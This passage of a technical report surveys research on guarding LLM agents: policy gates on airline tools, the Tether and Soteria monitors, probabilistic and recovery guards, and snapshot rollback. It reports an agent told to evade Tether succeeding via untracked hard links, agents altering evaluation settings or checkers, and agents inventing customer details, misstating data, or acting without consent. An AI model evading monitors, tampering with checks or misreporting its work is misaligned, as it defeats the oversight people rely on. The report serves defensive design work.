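*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of such gates on AI agents. It uses the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The agent receives the airline's policy as a document, but the booking tools do not enforce it, so if the agent cancels a booking that the policy protects, the tool reports success. With OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

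The researchers wrote four gates as short Python functions. Each one reads the proposed call and the database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The gates never write to the database or consult an AI model. They enforce these rules:

- The agent may cancel a booking only if its fare, timing, insurance and flight status permit it.
- Changes to baggage must follow the airline's allowances and prices.
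- The number of passengers on a booking cannot change.
- The agent must read a record before changing it. (This rule depends on the history of the session as well as the present state.)

A run counted as a success if the database ended in the correct state.

| Agent model | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated with new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
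| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gpt-4o-mini result is solid, since repeating the experiment gave almost the same result. Nobody has repeated the gpt-5.2 experiment, and the 95% confidence interval for its gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may break the airline's rules less often and would then leave fewer violations for the gates to correct.

The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising gpt-4o-mini's chance of completing a task on all five attempts from 8.0% to 26.0%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks where a gate rejected something; the success rate on these rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

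In one task, a customer gives a false booking time to make a forbidden cancellation look allowed. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without gates did so in at most one of 16. The gate read the booking time from the database, so it didn't matter whether the agent believed the customer.

The gains disappeared where the tools already enforced the rules. In the benchmark's retail domain, a forbidden cancellation produces an error and changes nothing. Success on eight retail tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, a difference that could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a bug that blocked corrected requests. On BFCL, a more general test of tool use, their gate rejected nothing in 200 entries. A company should therefore find out what its tools already refuse before it writes any gates.

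### What a wrong rejection costs

Reddy and colleagues also checked each rejection against the benchmark's reference solution, and counted it as wrong if the reference solution included the blocked call. They included a fifth gate, for basic economy fares, that was not in the main experiment.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct rejections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
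| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |

The baggage gate blocked 40 calls that the agent needed to make. Its code is deterministic, so if the agent repeats a correct call, the gate blocks it every time. With gpt-5.2, the agent did worse with the gates than without them on three tasks where gates fired.

Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement. However, removing it from the five gates lowered success by only 2 points, and removing any of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points. These differences are small and have no confidence intervals, so the contribution of each gate is much less certain than the total improvement.

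The size of the effect should be treated with caution for other reasons too. The researchers tested the gates on the same tasks throughout, and did not try stating the four rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions. Some of the gain may come from the explanation that accompanies each rejection. The gain was 30 points on eight tasks chosen because this kind of violation is common in them, so a company's own results will depend heavily on how often its agent breaks the rules.

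Designers also have to decide what happens when a gate crashes. These gates let the call through, which avoids wrong rejections but misses any violation in that call. That may be reasonable for an order the company can cancel, but rejecting the call seems better for an email that might contain the customer list, because the company can't unsend it.

### Running a shell command in a copy first

The airline gates could compute the effect of a call from its named fields, such as a booking number and a number of passengers. A shell command has no such fields, so *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs the command before deciding whether to allow it.

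Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds any outgoing network request at a proxy. It records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, and translates them into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

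The state includes a label for how sensitive each file's contents are. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because overwriting the report made it confidential.

The policy is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues used an AI model to help write Lean-checked proofs of seven invariants. One is that secret data never enters the agent's working memory if none was there at the start. The proofs use induction, so they cover permitted sequences of any length.

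The proofs cover only sequences of *abstract* actions. If Tether translates a system call wrongly, the proof still holds but doesn't describe what happened on the machine. This happened during development. An AI agent instructed to get past Tether succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version, partly because Tether did not track hard links, which give one file a second name. After three rounds of fixes, the success rate was zero.

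Sistla and colleagues then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding and system administration. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor in Claude Code that uses an AI model to judge each command.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, with Tether's policy in its instructions | 89.2% | 3.5% |

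Tether's perfect score applies only to runs in which it could trace and model every action. The score excludes background processes and databases, which Tether can block entirely but can't yet analyse. It also excludes attacks that depend on the meaning of a change, such as a malicious edit to code that the agent is allowed to edit. Judging the content was necessary for 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other. The researchers also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so its error rate on unfamiliar work could be higher.

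Of the 74 wrongly blocked runs, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task had not asked for, and seven involved contact with undeclared hosts. It is reasonable to ask a person about either. The remaining 17 involved commands such as a text search across the whole disk, which opens every file, including secret ones. System calls don't show which contents the agent used, so Tether treats them all as used.

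Even a 4.7% error rate is a burden when attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand is an attack, Tether would block that run and about 47 harmless ones. After so many false alarms, a person reviewing the blocked runs might well start approving them without looking.

### Verifying the plan before the first step

A gate that checks one action at a time can let an agent start a job that it can't finish within the rules. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent first writes a complete plan as a flowchart in which each arrow is a tool call with a condition attached. A program called Dafny then tries to prove that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it complies with the policy.

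In one example, a plan cancels any booking made within the last 24 hours but never checks whether the customer has already taken one of the flights. Dafny finds the missing step before the agent calls any tool, and the agent repairs the plan. A monitor still checks each call during execution, because the agent may depart from the plan, or Dafny may fail to verify the plan within eight retries. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look at the remaining steps of the plan for another way to proceed.

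Soteria had no violations when tested with four AI models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four, it completed 88.0% of the τ²-bench airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative. On retail tasks, the figures were 90.4% and 46.5%.

The monitor blocks exactly what counts as a violation, so the result of zero violations is less impressive than it looks. It is harder to make sure the formulas capture the policy. The researchers used an AI model to draft the formulas and checked them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 formulas for the airline. They also corrected wrong formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

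The improvement in tasks completed without violations is more informative. In a separate test on the airline tasks, He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time. With verified plans alone, GPT-5.4-mini had 12 violations and Gemini 3 Flash had 22. Adding the monitor reduced both to zero. Gemini completed 62% of tasks with or without the monitor, but the monitor raised the share completed without a violation from 38% to 62%. Blocking bad calls therefore did not lower Gemini's overall completion rate, probably because it had a plan to return to.

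On Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks involving files and documents, Soteria more clearly reduced task completion. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the tasks with no protection, though most of these runs broke a rule, and 18.6% with Soteria. On the airline tasks, Soteria raised the average cost per task from $0.32 to $0.80 because it made a new plan after each customer message. On Toolathlon it needed only one plan per task, and the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

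### Substituting an action when refusal is unsafe

Rejecting an action helps only if the agent can safely do nothing. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where it can't, such as a car heading towards an obstacle. The paper's system, ReGuard, is a small language model that learns from simulated outcomes how close the agent will come to failure if it does its best from now on, and which action to take instead if the proposed one leads to failure.

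In one test, a shopping agent had to bring an over-budget cart under $50 before checkout by removing at most five items. A gate that only rejected actions could leave the cart over budget when time ran out. An agent that removed cheap items first would also fail, even though each removal brought the total closer to the limit. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same small model before training. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training, but eight carts are too few to compare the methods reliably.

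In the larger driving test, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a filter with direct access to the simulator's state. ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, recognising only 56% of the actions from which its recovery would fail. Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor that looked only one step ahead. It often warned too late for any recovery, which is the same problem as a gate that tests S instead of S\*.

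This approach needs a simulator that reliably reports whether an outcome was safe. That is feasible for a shopping cart with a fixed budget, but much harder for a company's email, where the harm may depend on how a stranger reacts.

### Estimating the chance of an unsafe state

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no test with a probability. It describes the state with a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and records how often the agent moved from each state to each other state in earlier runs. These frequencies form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

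In simulated household tasks with gpt-4o-mini, the results depended strongly on the type of intervention:

| Intervention | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent and let it reconsider | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

With the strictest stopping rule, at least 86% of runs avoided an unsafe outcome but did not complete the task. A warning preserved most of the agent's usefulness but left about one run in seven unsafe, because the agent could ignore the warning or respond badly to it.

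The threshold is also hard to choose. In simulated driving, a threshold of 0.3 produced no false alarms on safe runs, while 0.5 produced false alarms on 75% of them and 0.7 on all of them. At 0.3, warnings came up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, but in one scenario the warning came only a hundredth of a second before.

Wang, Wei and colleagues learned each model from just 30 runs. By their own analysis, they would have needed at least 185 to be 95% confident that the estimated probability was within 0.1 of the true one. Even then, the guarantee assumes that the few facts in the state include everything that affects what happens next. The frequencies also describe one agent's behavior, so a company that switches its agent to a new model would have to collect them again.

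### What the guarantees depend on

All these systems need some way to predict the effect of an action, and that is usually their weakest point.

| System | How it predicts effects | What its guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Airline gates | From the fields of the call and the database | The code matches the airline's policy, and the tool does what its fields indicate. |
| Tether | By running the command in a copy and tracing system calls | Tether translates every relevant system call correctly, and no effect escapes the tracing. |
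| Soteria | From a written description of each tool's inputs and results | The descriptions match the tools, and the formulas match the policy. |
| ReGuard | From outcomes in a simulator | It has no formal guarantee, and its performance depends on how closely the simulator resembles real use. |
| ProbGuard | From frequencies in earlier runs | There are enough runs, and the next state depends only on the facts in the current one. |

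A wrong prediction can cause harm even if the system detects it. Soteria compares each tool's result with the tool's description and stops the run if they disagree, but by then the tool has acted. If a refund tool pays a customer twice, stopping the agent prevents further mistakes but doesn't recover the money.

Using both kinds of protection is probably most reliable for the accounts agent. The company can put payments and orders behind tools with named fields, so a gate only has to add up numbers, and use permissions to keep the shell from accessing money or the ledger.

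### Safe steps and unfinished tasks

Keeping every step inside the permitted set doesn't ensure that an agent finishes its work. An accounts agent that never orders anything, for example, stays within its budget but leaves its purchasing undone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that blocking unsafe actions one at a time does not reliably produce tasks that are both safe and complete. The review gave the evidence for this its lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single experiment.

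That experiment comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on an earlier version of the airline and retail benchmark. In the versions with a verifier, the same model also checked each proposed action before the agent carried it out. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden proposals, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. Checking also multiplied the number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, by 2.0 to 2.8.

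The verifier did not cause the low completion rate, however. Without it, the agents still completed only between 0% and 2.6% of tasks safely. A rejection on its own made only a small difference. Counting unsafe successes, runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. The rate fell to 7.7% for runs with both.

The verifier also seems to have missed the most common violation, making up a customer's details. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to give identifying information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. A verifier that checks only the proposed call might not flag a plausible name. Sah and colleagues suggest a simple program that rejects any identifier that did not appear earlier in the session.

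The results from Reddy and colleagues and He and colleagues are more encouraging, and suggest that how much blocking reduces task success depends on the quality of the check and on what the agent can do next. Agents can still get stuck. In one airline task, gpt-4o-mini repeatedly hit the same gate and failed all five attempts. The success rates are also not directly comparable, because Reddy and colleagues checked only the final database. An agent that changed the right booking without verifying the customer's identity would count as a success in their experiment but as a violation in Sah and colleagues' experiment.

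## Measuring the state and restoring it after a violation

A gate that adds a new order to the project's total gives the wrong result if that total is already wrong. Gates and permissions also fail sometimes, and then the company has to notice that a constraint no longer holds and repair the damage. Checking orders and recovering from violations both require good measurements, which are harder to get for a company's records than for the pressure in a pipe.

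### Missing, old and indirect measurements

Some variables have no sensor. A scan can find copies of the customer list on the company's file server, but not on an employee's offline laptop, so a clean scan only rules out copies in the places it covered. The check should therefore have three possible results: the constraint holds, it doesn't hold, or nobody can tell. The company has to decide in advance how to respond to the third, as Airbus did for the unreliable air data on Air France 447. If the order database stops responding, the agent could keep filing receipts but stop ordering.

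Other measurements are correct when taken but may be out of date by the time the agent acts, because the state can change while the model chooses an action. *Mind the Gap* (2025) treats the interval between check and action as a security weakness that an attacker can exploit by changing the state. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) traces the problem in web-browsing agents to the lack of a single operation that checks a page and acts on it. Checking again just before clicking shortens the interval but doesn't remove it. Agents also reuse values from earlier in the conversation. *S-Bus* (2026) gives the example of an agent that fetches a value at step 5 and uses it at step 12 without fetching it again. If each step takes twenty seconds, the value is more than two minutes old by then.

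Even a new reading can be out of date. Zheng, Long and Yao (2026) point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that some copies of a database lag behind others. A response can also time out after a change has gone through, so an agent that sees no confirmation may place the same order twice. One remedy is to give each record a version number and reject any change based on an old version, but this also rejects changes that are still safe. In the paper's example, an agent has read that a set of data is ready for release. An audit update and a failed validation test both raise the version number, but only the failed test makes the release unsafe. Testing the condition itself at the moment of writing is more precise.

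A proxy is a measurement that stands in for something the company can't measure directly, and it can stop matching what it stands for. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) studied programs that limit what agents spend on calls to AI models. Such a program has to estimate the cost before each call, for example from the length of the text. In the worst case Khan observed with one provider, the true token count was 1.88 times the estimate, so Khan doubled the estimate for safety. That margin may stop working if the provider changes how it divides text into tokens. It can also fail with models that do hidden reasoning, because the provider charges for the reasoning but the program's limit on output doesn't cover it. The program's count could then stay under the limit while the bill went over it.

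The company can catch drift by comparing the proxy with an independent measurement, such as by checking its order database against each month's invoices and bank statement. It can also test a backup by restoring it, because a correct fingerprint doesn't show that anyone still has the password. The largest gap the company finds is a reasonable first value for *e*, the measurement error in the budget alarm formula.

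### Two agents and one budget

Suppose the company adds a second agent to the project, which has $300 left.

1. Agent A reads that $300 remains.
2. Agent B reads that $300 remains.
3. Agent A orders a $200 chair, which brings the total to $4,900.
4. Agent B orders a $200 printer, which brings the total to $5,100.

Both agents read the correct balance, but the project is $100 over its limit. The overrun grows with the number of agents. If *n* agents all read a balance of *b* and each then spends *s*, they exceed the limit by *n* × *s* − *b*, so ten agents making $200 purchases from a $300 balance would overspend by $1,700.

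The order database, which handles one order at a time, prevents this only if placing an order and recording it are the same operation. They often aren't, because the agent orders on a supplier's website and records the purchase afterwards. The solution is to reserve the money first. Agent A asks the budget record for $200. The record tests whether at least $200 is available and subtracts it in one indivisible step, which leaves $100. Agent B's request for $200 then fails before B has contacted its supplier. The constraint becomes:

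> spent + committed + reserved ≤ $5,000

If the chair turns out to cost $185, the company moves $185 from "reserved" to "committed" and makes the other $15 available again.

A reservation also lets the company safely handle orders with an unclear outcome. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents that separates a preliminary check, which holds nothing, from a reservation for the most an operation could use. If the operation certainly never started, the system releases the whole reservation. If that is uncertain and there is no better measurement, it counts the maximum as used. When a supplier's website times out, the company would treat the full $200 as spent until someone finds out whether the order went through. This may block a purchase that the project could afford, but it can't cause an overrun.

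Khan tested the race with several agents sharing one budget for model calls. A version that checked the balance and then spent without a lock went over the limit in all 30 runs. Three versions that handled the balance properly, including an ordinary counter with a lock, never did. Khan's version is written in Rust, whose compiler rejects a program that tries to use the same budget twice. It kept to the limit no better than the locked counter, but it doesn't rely on programmers remembering to add a lock.

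Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets, from 21 open-source projects. The full catalogue has 110 entries, including related design gaps and feature requests. Of these, 11 involve work split among several agents and 27 involve agents that keep retrying. The counts don't show how common overruns are, because Khan looked for projects with signs of the problem. Two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately.

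Reserving money ties up more than is needed when nobody knows the price in advance. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, though the median was 2.5 times. If ten agents each reserve $30 for a call that costs $5, they tie up the whole $300 to spend $50. More exact counting brought the reservation close to the true cost but added roughly one to two seconds per call. The accounts agent mostly buys things with a listed price, so its reservations would tie up little extra money.

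### What happens when the record is wrong

Reservations and gates both rely on a stored record of the state. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) corrupted such a record to see how much damage this would do. In their simulation, an agent worked through a 15-step procurement project, with steps such as selecting a vendor and placing the main order. A scripted user asked for the steps out of order and changed the plan midway.

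A program outside the conversation recorded which steps were done, blocked or cancelled. On each relevant turn, it showed the agent what the record implied, for example that a step was already done. It did not register any step that the record ruled out. A run succeeded only if the agent carried out every permitted request exactly once, repeated a step when the user explicitly ordered it, and did nothing else.

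The researchers switched "done" marks on or off at random and deleted some of the prerequisites between steps. The agent was Qwen3-235B, an open model, used without extra reasoning on each turn. They ran it 128 times with an uncorrupted record and 64 times at each corruption rate.

| Chance of corruption, per step and turn | Average corruptions per run | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98% |
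| 0.1% | 0.84 | 72% |
| 0.3% | 1.95 | 41% |
| 1% | 6.45 | 6% |
| 3% | 18.4 | 0% |

The same agent succeeded in 34% of runs when it had only the conversation. Two errors per run therefore removed most of the record's benefit, and six made the record much worse than having none.

Most of the damage came from the agent following wrong instructions. At the lowest corruption rate, this made it miss 16 steps, and the gate blocked it from registering another six. At the next rate, the figures were 40 and 14. A more obedient agent would have done no better, since it would have followed those instructions too.

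The type of error also mattered. In runs at these two rates with exactly one corruption, a false "done" mark ruined all 12 runs, a missing "done" mark ruined seven of 14, and a deleted prerequisite ruined none of 16. A false "done" mark is so harmful because the step never happens and nothing prompts anyone to check. Similarly, wrongly recording last night's backup as complete is worse for the accounts agent's company than wrongly recording it as missing, which only leads to an extra backup.

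Zhang and colleagues also had a log of every step the program had accepted. New entries could only go at the end, and the corruption never touched it. When they rebuilt the "done" marks from this log, they recovered the right decision in 409 of the 417 cases where corruption had changed it. They could not restore deleted prerequisites this way, because the log had never contained them. They calculated these results from recorded runs without running the agent again, so the results show that the information was available, but not how the repaired runs would have ended.

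A log of the agent's messages would have been a poor substitute for measuring the state. In a related test with a smaller model, the gate refused a step in 86 replies, and 70 of those still looked as though the agent had done the work. When the program told the agent about the refusal before the agent finished its reply, none of 89 replies looked that way.

### Protecting the counter, the log and the checker

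Corruption in the experiment was random, but an agent trying to get past a limit could choose which entry to change. If it can write to the budget counter, it can change $5,100 back to $4,700, and the check then passes although the company owes as much as before.

The company therefore has to treat everything the check relies on as part of the protected state. For the budget, this includes:

- the counter
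- the log from which someone could recalculate it
- the program that compares the counter with the limit, along with its settings and schedule
- the channel that carries the alarm

The full constraint is that the total is within the limit, the counter matches the log, and the checking program is the approved version. Turning off the checker is then a violation even if the agent never overspends. This is a real risk because, according to OpenAI, some of its agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026.

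The log has to be out of the agent's reach. Ideally, the payment service writes the entries, because an agent that keeps its own log can leave things out. The checker should send a message after every run, even when it finds nothing wrong, and the company should treat a missing message as an alarm. Otherwise an agent could stop the checker without anyone noticing. The company can test the whole chain by putting a file of made-up customer records in a public folder and seeing whether the alarm goes off.

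Even with all this, the company still has to verify the checker. It can only make the checker small enough for a person to inspect, as Anderson required of a reference monitor, and compare its results with a record the agent can't reach, such as the bank's.

### Damage before detection

If a violation starts just after a check, it continues until the next one. As with the margin for the budget alarm, the maximum damage is the rate of damage multiplied by the delay. An agent that makes 40 bad writes a minute to a database, with a check every five minutes, can make 200 before the check finds them. If a violation is equally likely to start at any point between checks, the average is 100 bad writes.

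The delay also includes the time needed to run the check and stop the agent. If that takes another minute and a half, the maximum rises to 260. To keep the maximum to 20, the company would have to find and stop the problem within 30 seconds or limit the agent to about three writes a minute.

The limit of 200 writes assumes that the check always works. If each check has an independent 50% chance of missing the violation, there is no fixed maximum, and the average rises from 100 to 300. Counting writes can also understate the harm, since a single write can delete a whole table, and other programs may copy the bad data before anyone finds it.

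Detecting a problem also doesn't help unless someone acts on it properly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Errors typically entered early, after about 18% of the run. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. No response fully removed the error, usually because the agents changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it.

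These figures probably understate how well agents repair errors, since runs in which an agent caught and fixed an error would often have succeeded and so been left out of the sample. An AI model also did the labelling, and nobody has compared its labels with human ones. Still, the figures show why an alarm should lead to a defined repair and another check of the state, rather than just a request that the agent try again.

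### Snapshots, compensation and delayed release

How much the company can repair depends on what the agent has done. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions by their effect on the world. Some, such as reading a file, change nothing. The others fall into three groups:

- **Reversible** actions have an exact opposite. Deleting a newly created file undoes its creation.
- **Compensable** actions have no exact opposite, but a further action can make the result acceptable. The company can cancel a booking and pay a fee.
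- **Irreversible** actions have no adequate remedy, or only one that costs too much. Deleting the only copy of a file is an example.

An action's group can depend on which constraint it violates. Zhai and colleagues list sending an email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. That works for a wrong delivery date, but a correction can't undo the disclosure of a customer list to a stranger. The group also depends on the state. Deleting last year's ledger is reversible only while a good backup exists.

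A snapshot is a saved copy of the state that the company can restore later. Snapshots work well for files, but restoring one discards any good work done since it was taken. If the last snapshot is an hour old and the violation began five minutes ago, the company loses 55 minutes of sound work. The company must also keep snapshots for longer than a violation can go unnoticed. If it keeps them for a week and finds the damage after ten days, every remaining snapshot contains the damage.

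A compensating action repairs one change and leaves the rest alone. In the race between the two agents, the company could cancel the $200 printer for a $20 fee. This would bring the total from $5,100 to $4,920 and satisfy the constraint again, but the company would not recover the fee.

The company can also delay an outside effect until it has checked the state. For example, it could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes and scan them for customer data every five minutes. The hold has to be longer than the time needed to find a problem and stop the email. Delays are less practical when the agent needs an answer before it can continue, or when a payment is due immediately.

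Zhai and colleagues argue that a better planner can't remove the cost of an action that someone later needs to reverse. The company can reduce that cost by choosing tools that allow cancellation and by leaving irreversible steps until last.

### Two systems that restore earlier states

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves the agent's working folder and conversation each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and conversation to that point and adds the note. It can't undo network requests or changes in outside services.

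The evaluation covered 82 engineering tasks, each with five to twelve requirements. After each failed submission, the agent learned the first unmet requirement from an automatic check. With GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 62.2% to 87.8%. In a separate test, the agent continued 50 failed runs from copies of the same state. It completed 30% when it could go back to an earlier state and 8% when it could not.

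One task shows why exact restoration matters. An agent had to repair a software library and leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged, but it ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent without AgentRewind made new damaged files that behaved correctly, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that started over recovered the originals but lost its repairs. An agent with AgentRewind went back to just before it ran the tool, which restored the files and kept the repairs.

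Restoring only some of the state can do more harm than good:

| Version of AgentRewind | Successful tasks |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

The last two did worse than the same agent with no ability to go back. If the files are not restored, the agent returns to an earlier conversation that no longer matches what is in the folder.

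The gain may be smaller elsewhere. Zhuang and colleagues built their tasks from ordinary operations that are often hard to undo, which suits a system like this. On an existing benchmark of terminal tasks, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. The agent also had an accurate check for detecting its failures, and a company would have to build its own.

*Planarian* covers more of the state, restoring files, running programs and database changes made through its own proxy. To take a snapshot, it pauses the agent's sandbox, saves its memory and files, and records how many database requests have gone through the proxy. For each request that changes the database, the proxy saves the original rows and records which rows changed. To return to a snapshot, Planarian undoes the later requests, latest first, and then restores the files and programs. The proxy rejects any request that it can't reverse,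 so the recovery rule also blocks some actions before they happen.

Planarian added about 1% to completion time on nine system administration tasks, less than 3% on 16 build and configuration tasks, and 3% on 50 database tasks. These figures come from replaying recorded actions, so they show that frequent snapshots add little time, but they don't measure how many real mistakes the snapshots would repair. The paper also reports scores up to 15 times better in the video game Mario, where the agent could return to a point before its character died.

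The prototype supports only database requests and assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If a colleague edits the same rows after the agent does, restoring the old values could erase the colleague's work.

### Outside effects that happen twice

Restoring an earlier state can cause a new violation. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends Bob $500 and then crashes. The software restores the agent to a point before the transfer, so the agent sends the money again and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

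Banks and payment services usually prevent duplicate payments with a reference number. If a request arrives twice with the same number, the service ignores the second. An ordinary program can repeat its request exactly, but an agent may write a new request with a new number, which the bank treats as a separate payment. In tests with a simulated bank, all ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restore did.

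Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 widely used systems for building or running agents. They found reports of repeated or leftover effects for all 12, including resent emails, repeated charges and tools that ran twice. None of the systems ensured that an external action happened exactly once. The survey relied mainly on users' reports and documentation, so it shows that the problem is widespread across products but not how often it occurs.

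Restoring an agent's state can also bring back an approval it has already used. In another test, an agent used a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After a restore, it had the approval again and used it to delete a different customer's data. The second deletion worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept its own list of used approvals.

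The paper proposes recording every irreversible action and, after a restore, having an AI model compare new requests with the record, but the researchers have not yet built or tested this. The accounts agent's company could more simply use a payment tool that accepts only the number of an open order, closes the order after paying it, and refuses to pay it again.

This works only if the order database stays out of the agent's snapshots. Suppose the company takes a snapshot when the total is $4,700, and the agent then orders a $250 desk. If someone restores the snapshot, including the budget counter, the counter returns to $4,700 but the company still owes $250 for the desk. The agent could then order a second desk, and the counter would show $4,950 while the true total was $5,200. The company must therefore not roll back records of outside effects when it restores everything else.

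### Which constraints can wait for detection

A company can rely on finding a violation afterwards if the check is dependable, the damage before detection is tolerable, and a repair leads back to an acceptable state. Otherwise it has to prevent the violation. The accounts agent's constraints divide as follows:

| Constraint | Is detection afterwards enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's ledger matches its fingerprint | Yes, if the company checks it before anyone uses the figures | A backup restores it exactly. |
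| The newest backup is less than 24 hours old | Only if the alarm comes early enough to make another | A late backup can't recover files lost in the meantime. |
| The project stays within $5,000 | Only for orders the company can cancel cheaply | A binding contract or a completed payment may be impossible to reverse. |
| Outsiders can't read the customer list | No | The company can't take back what someone has read. |
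| The agent can't alter the backups, counter, log or checker | No | Detection and repair depend on them. |

The budget needs both approaches. The company could let the agent place small, cancellable orders and check the total every hour, leaving a margin for what the agent can order between checks. The few purchases it can't cancel, such as the six-month subscription, would need a reservation and a gate. Routine purchases would then avoid wrongful refusals and delays.

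## Harms that no single state reveals

The accounts agent's company also wants a manager to approve every payment before it goes out. If the agent pays a supplier $400 for goods already on order, the project's total stays at $4,700 and all three of the company's constraints hold, whether or not a manager approved the payment. An auditor who looked only at the accounts afterward could not tell whether the manager had approved it.

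A state constraint leaves the agent free to choose its own route, and here that freedom includes the route that skips the manager.

### Successful runs that broke the rules

Benchmarks that score an agent on the final state have the same gap. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured it on τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer service benchmark τ²-bench. They ran three models four times on each airline and retail task. GPT-5 then read each transcript together with the company's policy and judged whether the agent had followed the policy in its actions, stated the policy correctly, reported data correctly, done what it claimed, respected the customer's wishes, and answered the customer's questions.

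| Agent model and domain | Success by the benchmark's score | Success with all six checks passed | Share of successes that failed a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

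In retail, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on the benchmark's own score but did worse once the checks counted.

The researchers read all 131 airline successes the judge had flagged and confirmed 93.8% to 95.2% of them, depending on the model. The judge therefore raised few false alarms, but the flagged cases can't show how many violations it missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which may have helped its score. The checks count every violation equally, so the percentages measure how often agents broke a rule, not how much harm they did.

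The paper's breakdown of the airline cases adds up to 178 violations, and in 95 of them the agent made a wrong or unsupported statement about the airline's policy or about data. In one run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed a regular membership, but then passed the case to a human colleague with a summary that described the customer as Gold. The database was unchanged, as the benchmark required, but the colleague might have paid compensation the customer was not entitled to.

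Another run is closer to the unapproved payment. A customer asked Kimi-K2-Thinking to put a refund on a travel certificate. The booking system rejected the certificate, and the agent switched to the customer's gift card without asking again. The final database matched the benchmark's answer exactly. According to the task description, this customer would have been happy with the gift card, so the missing consent did no damage, though it might have with another customer.

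These two cases need different remedies. A sent message is a fact about the world, but the benchmark's database doesn't include it. A company that keeps its sent messages could add a state constraint requiring every membership level stated in them to match the customer's account. The missing consent is harder to handle, because nobody could discover it by inspecting the booking.

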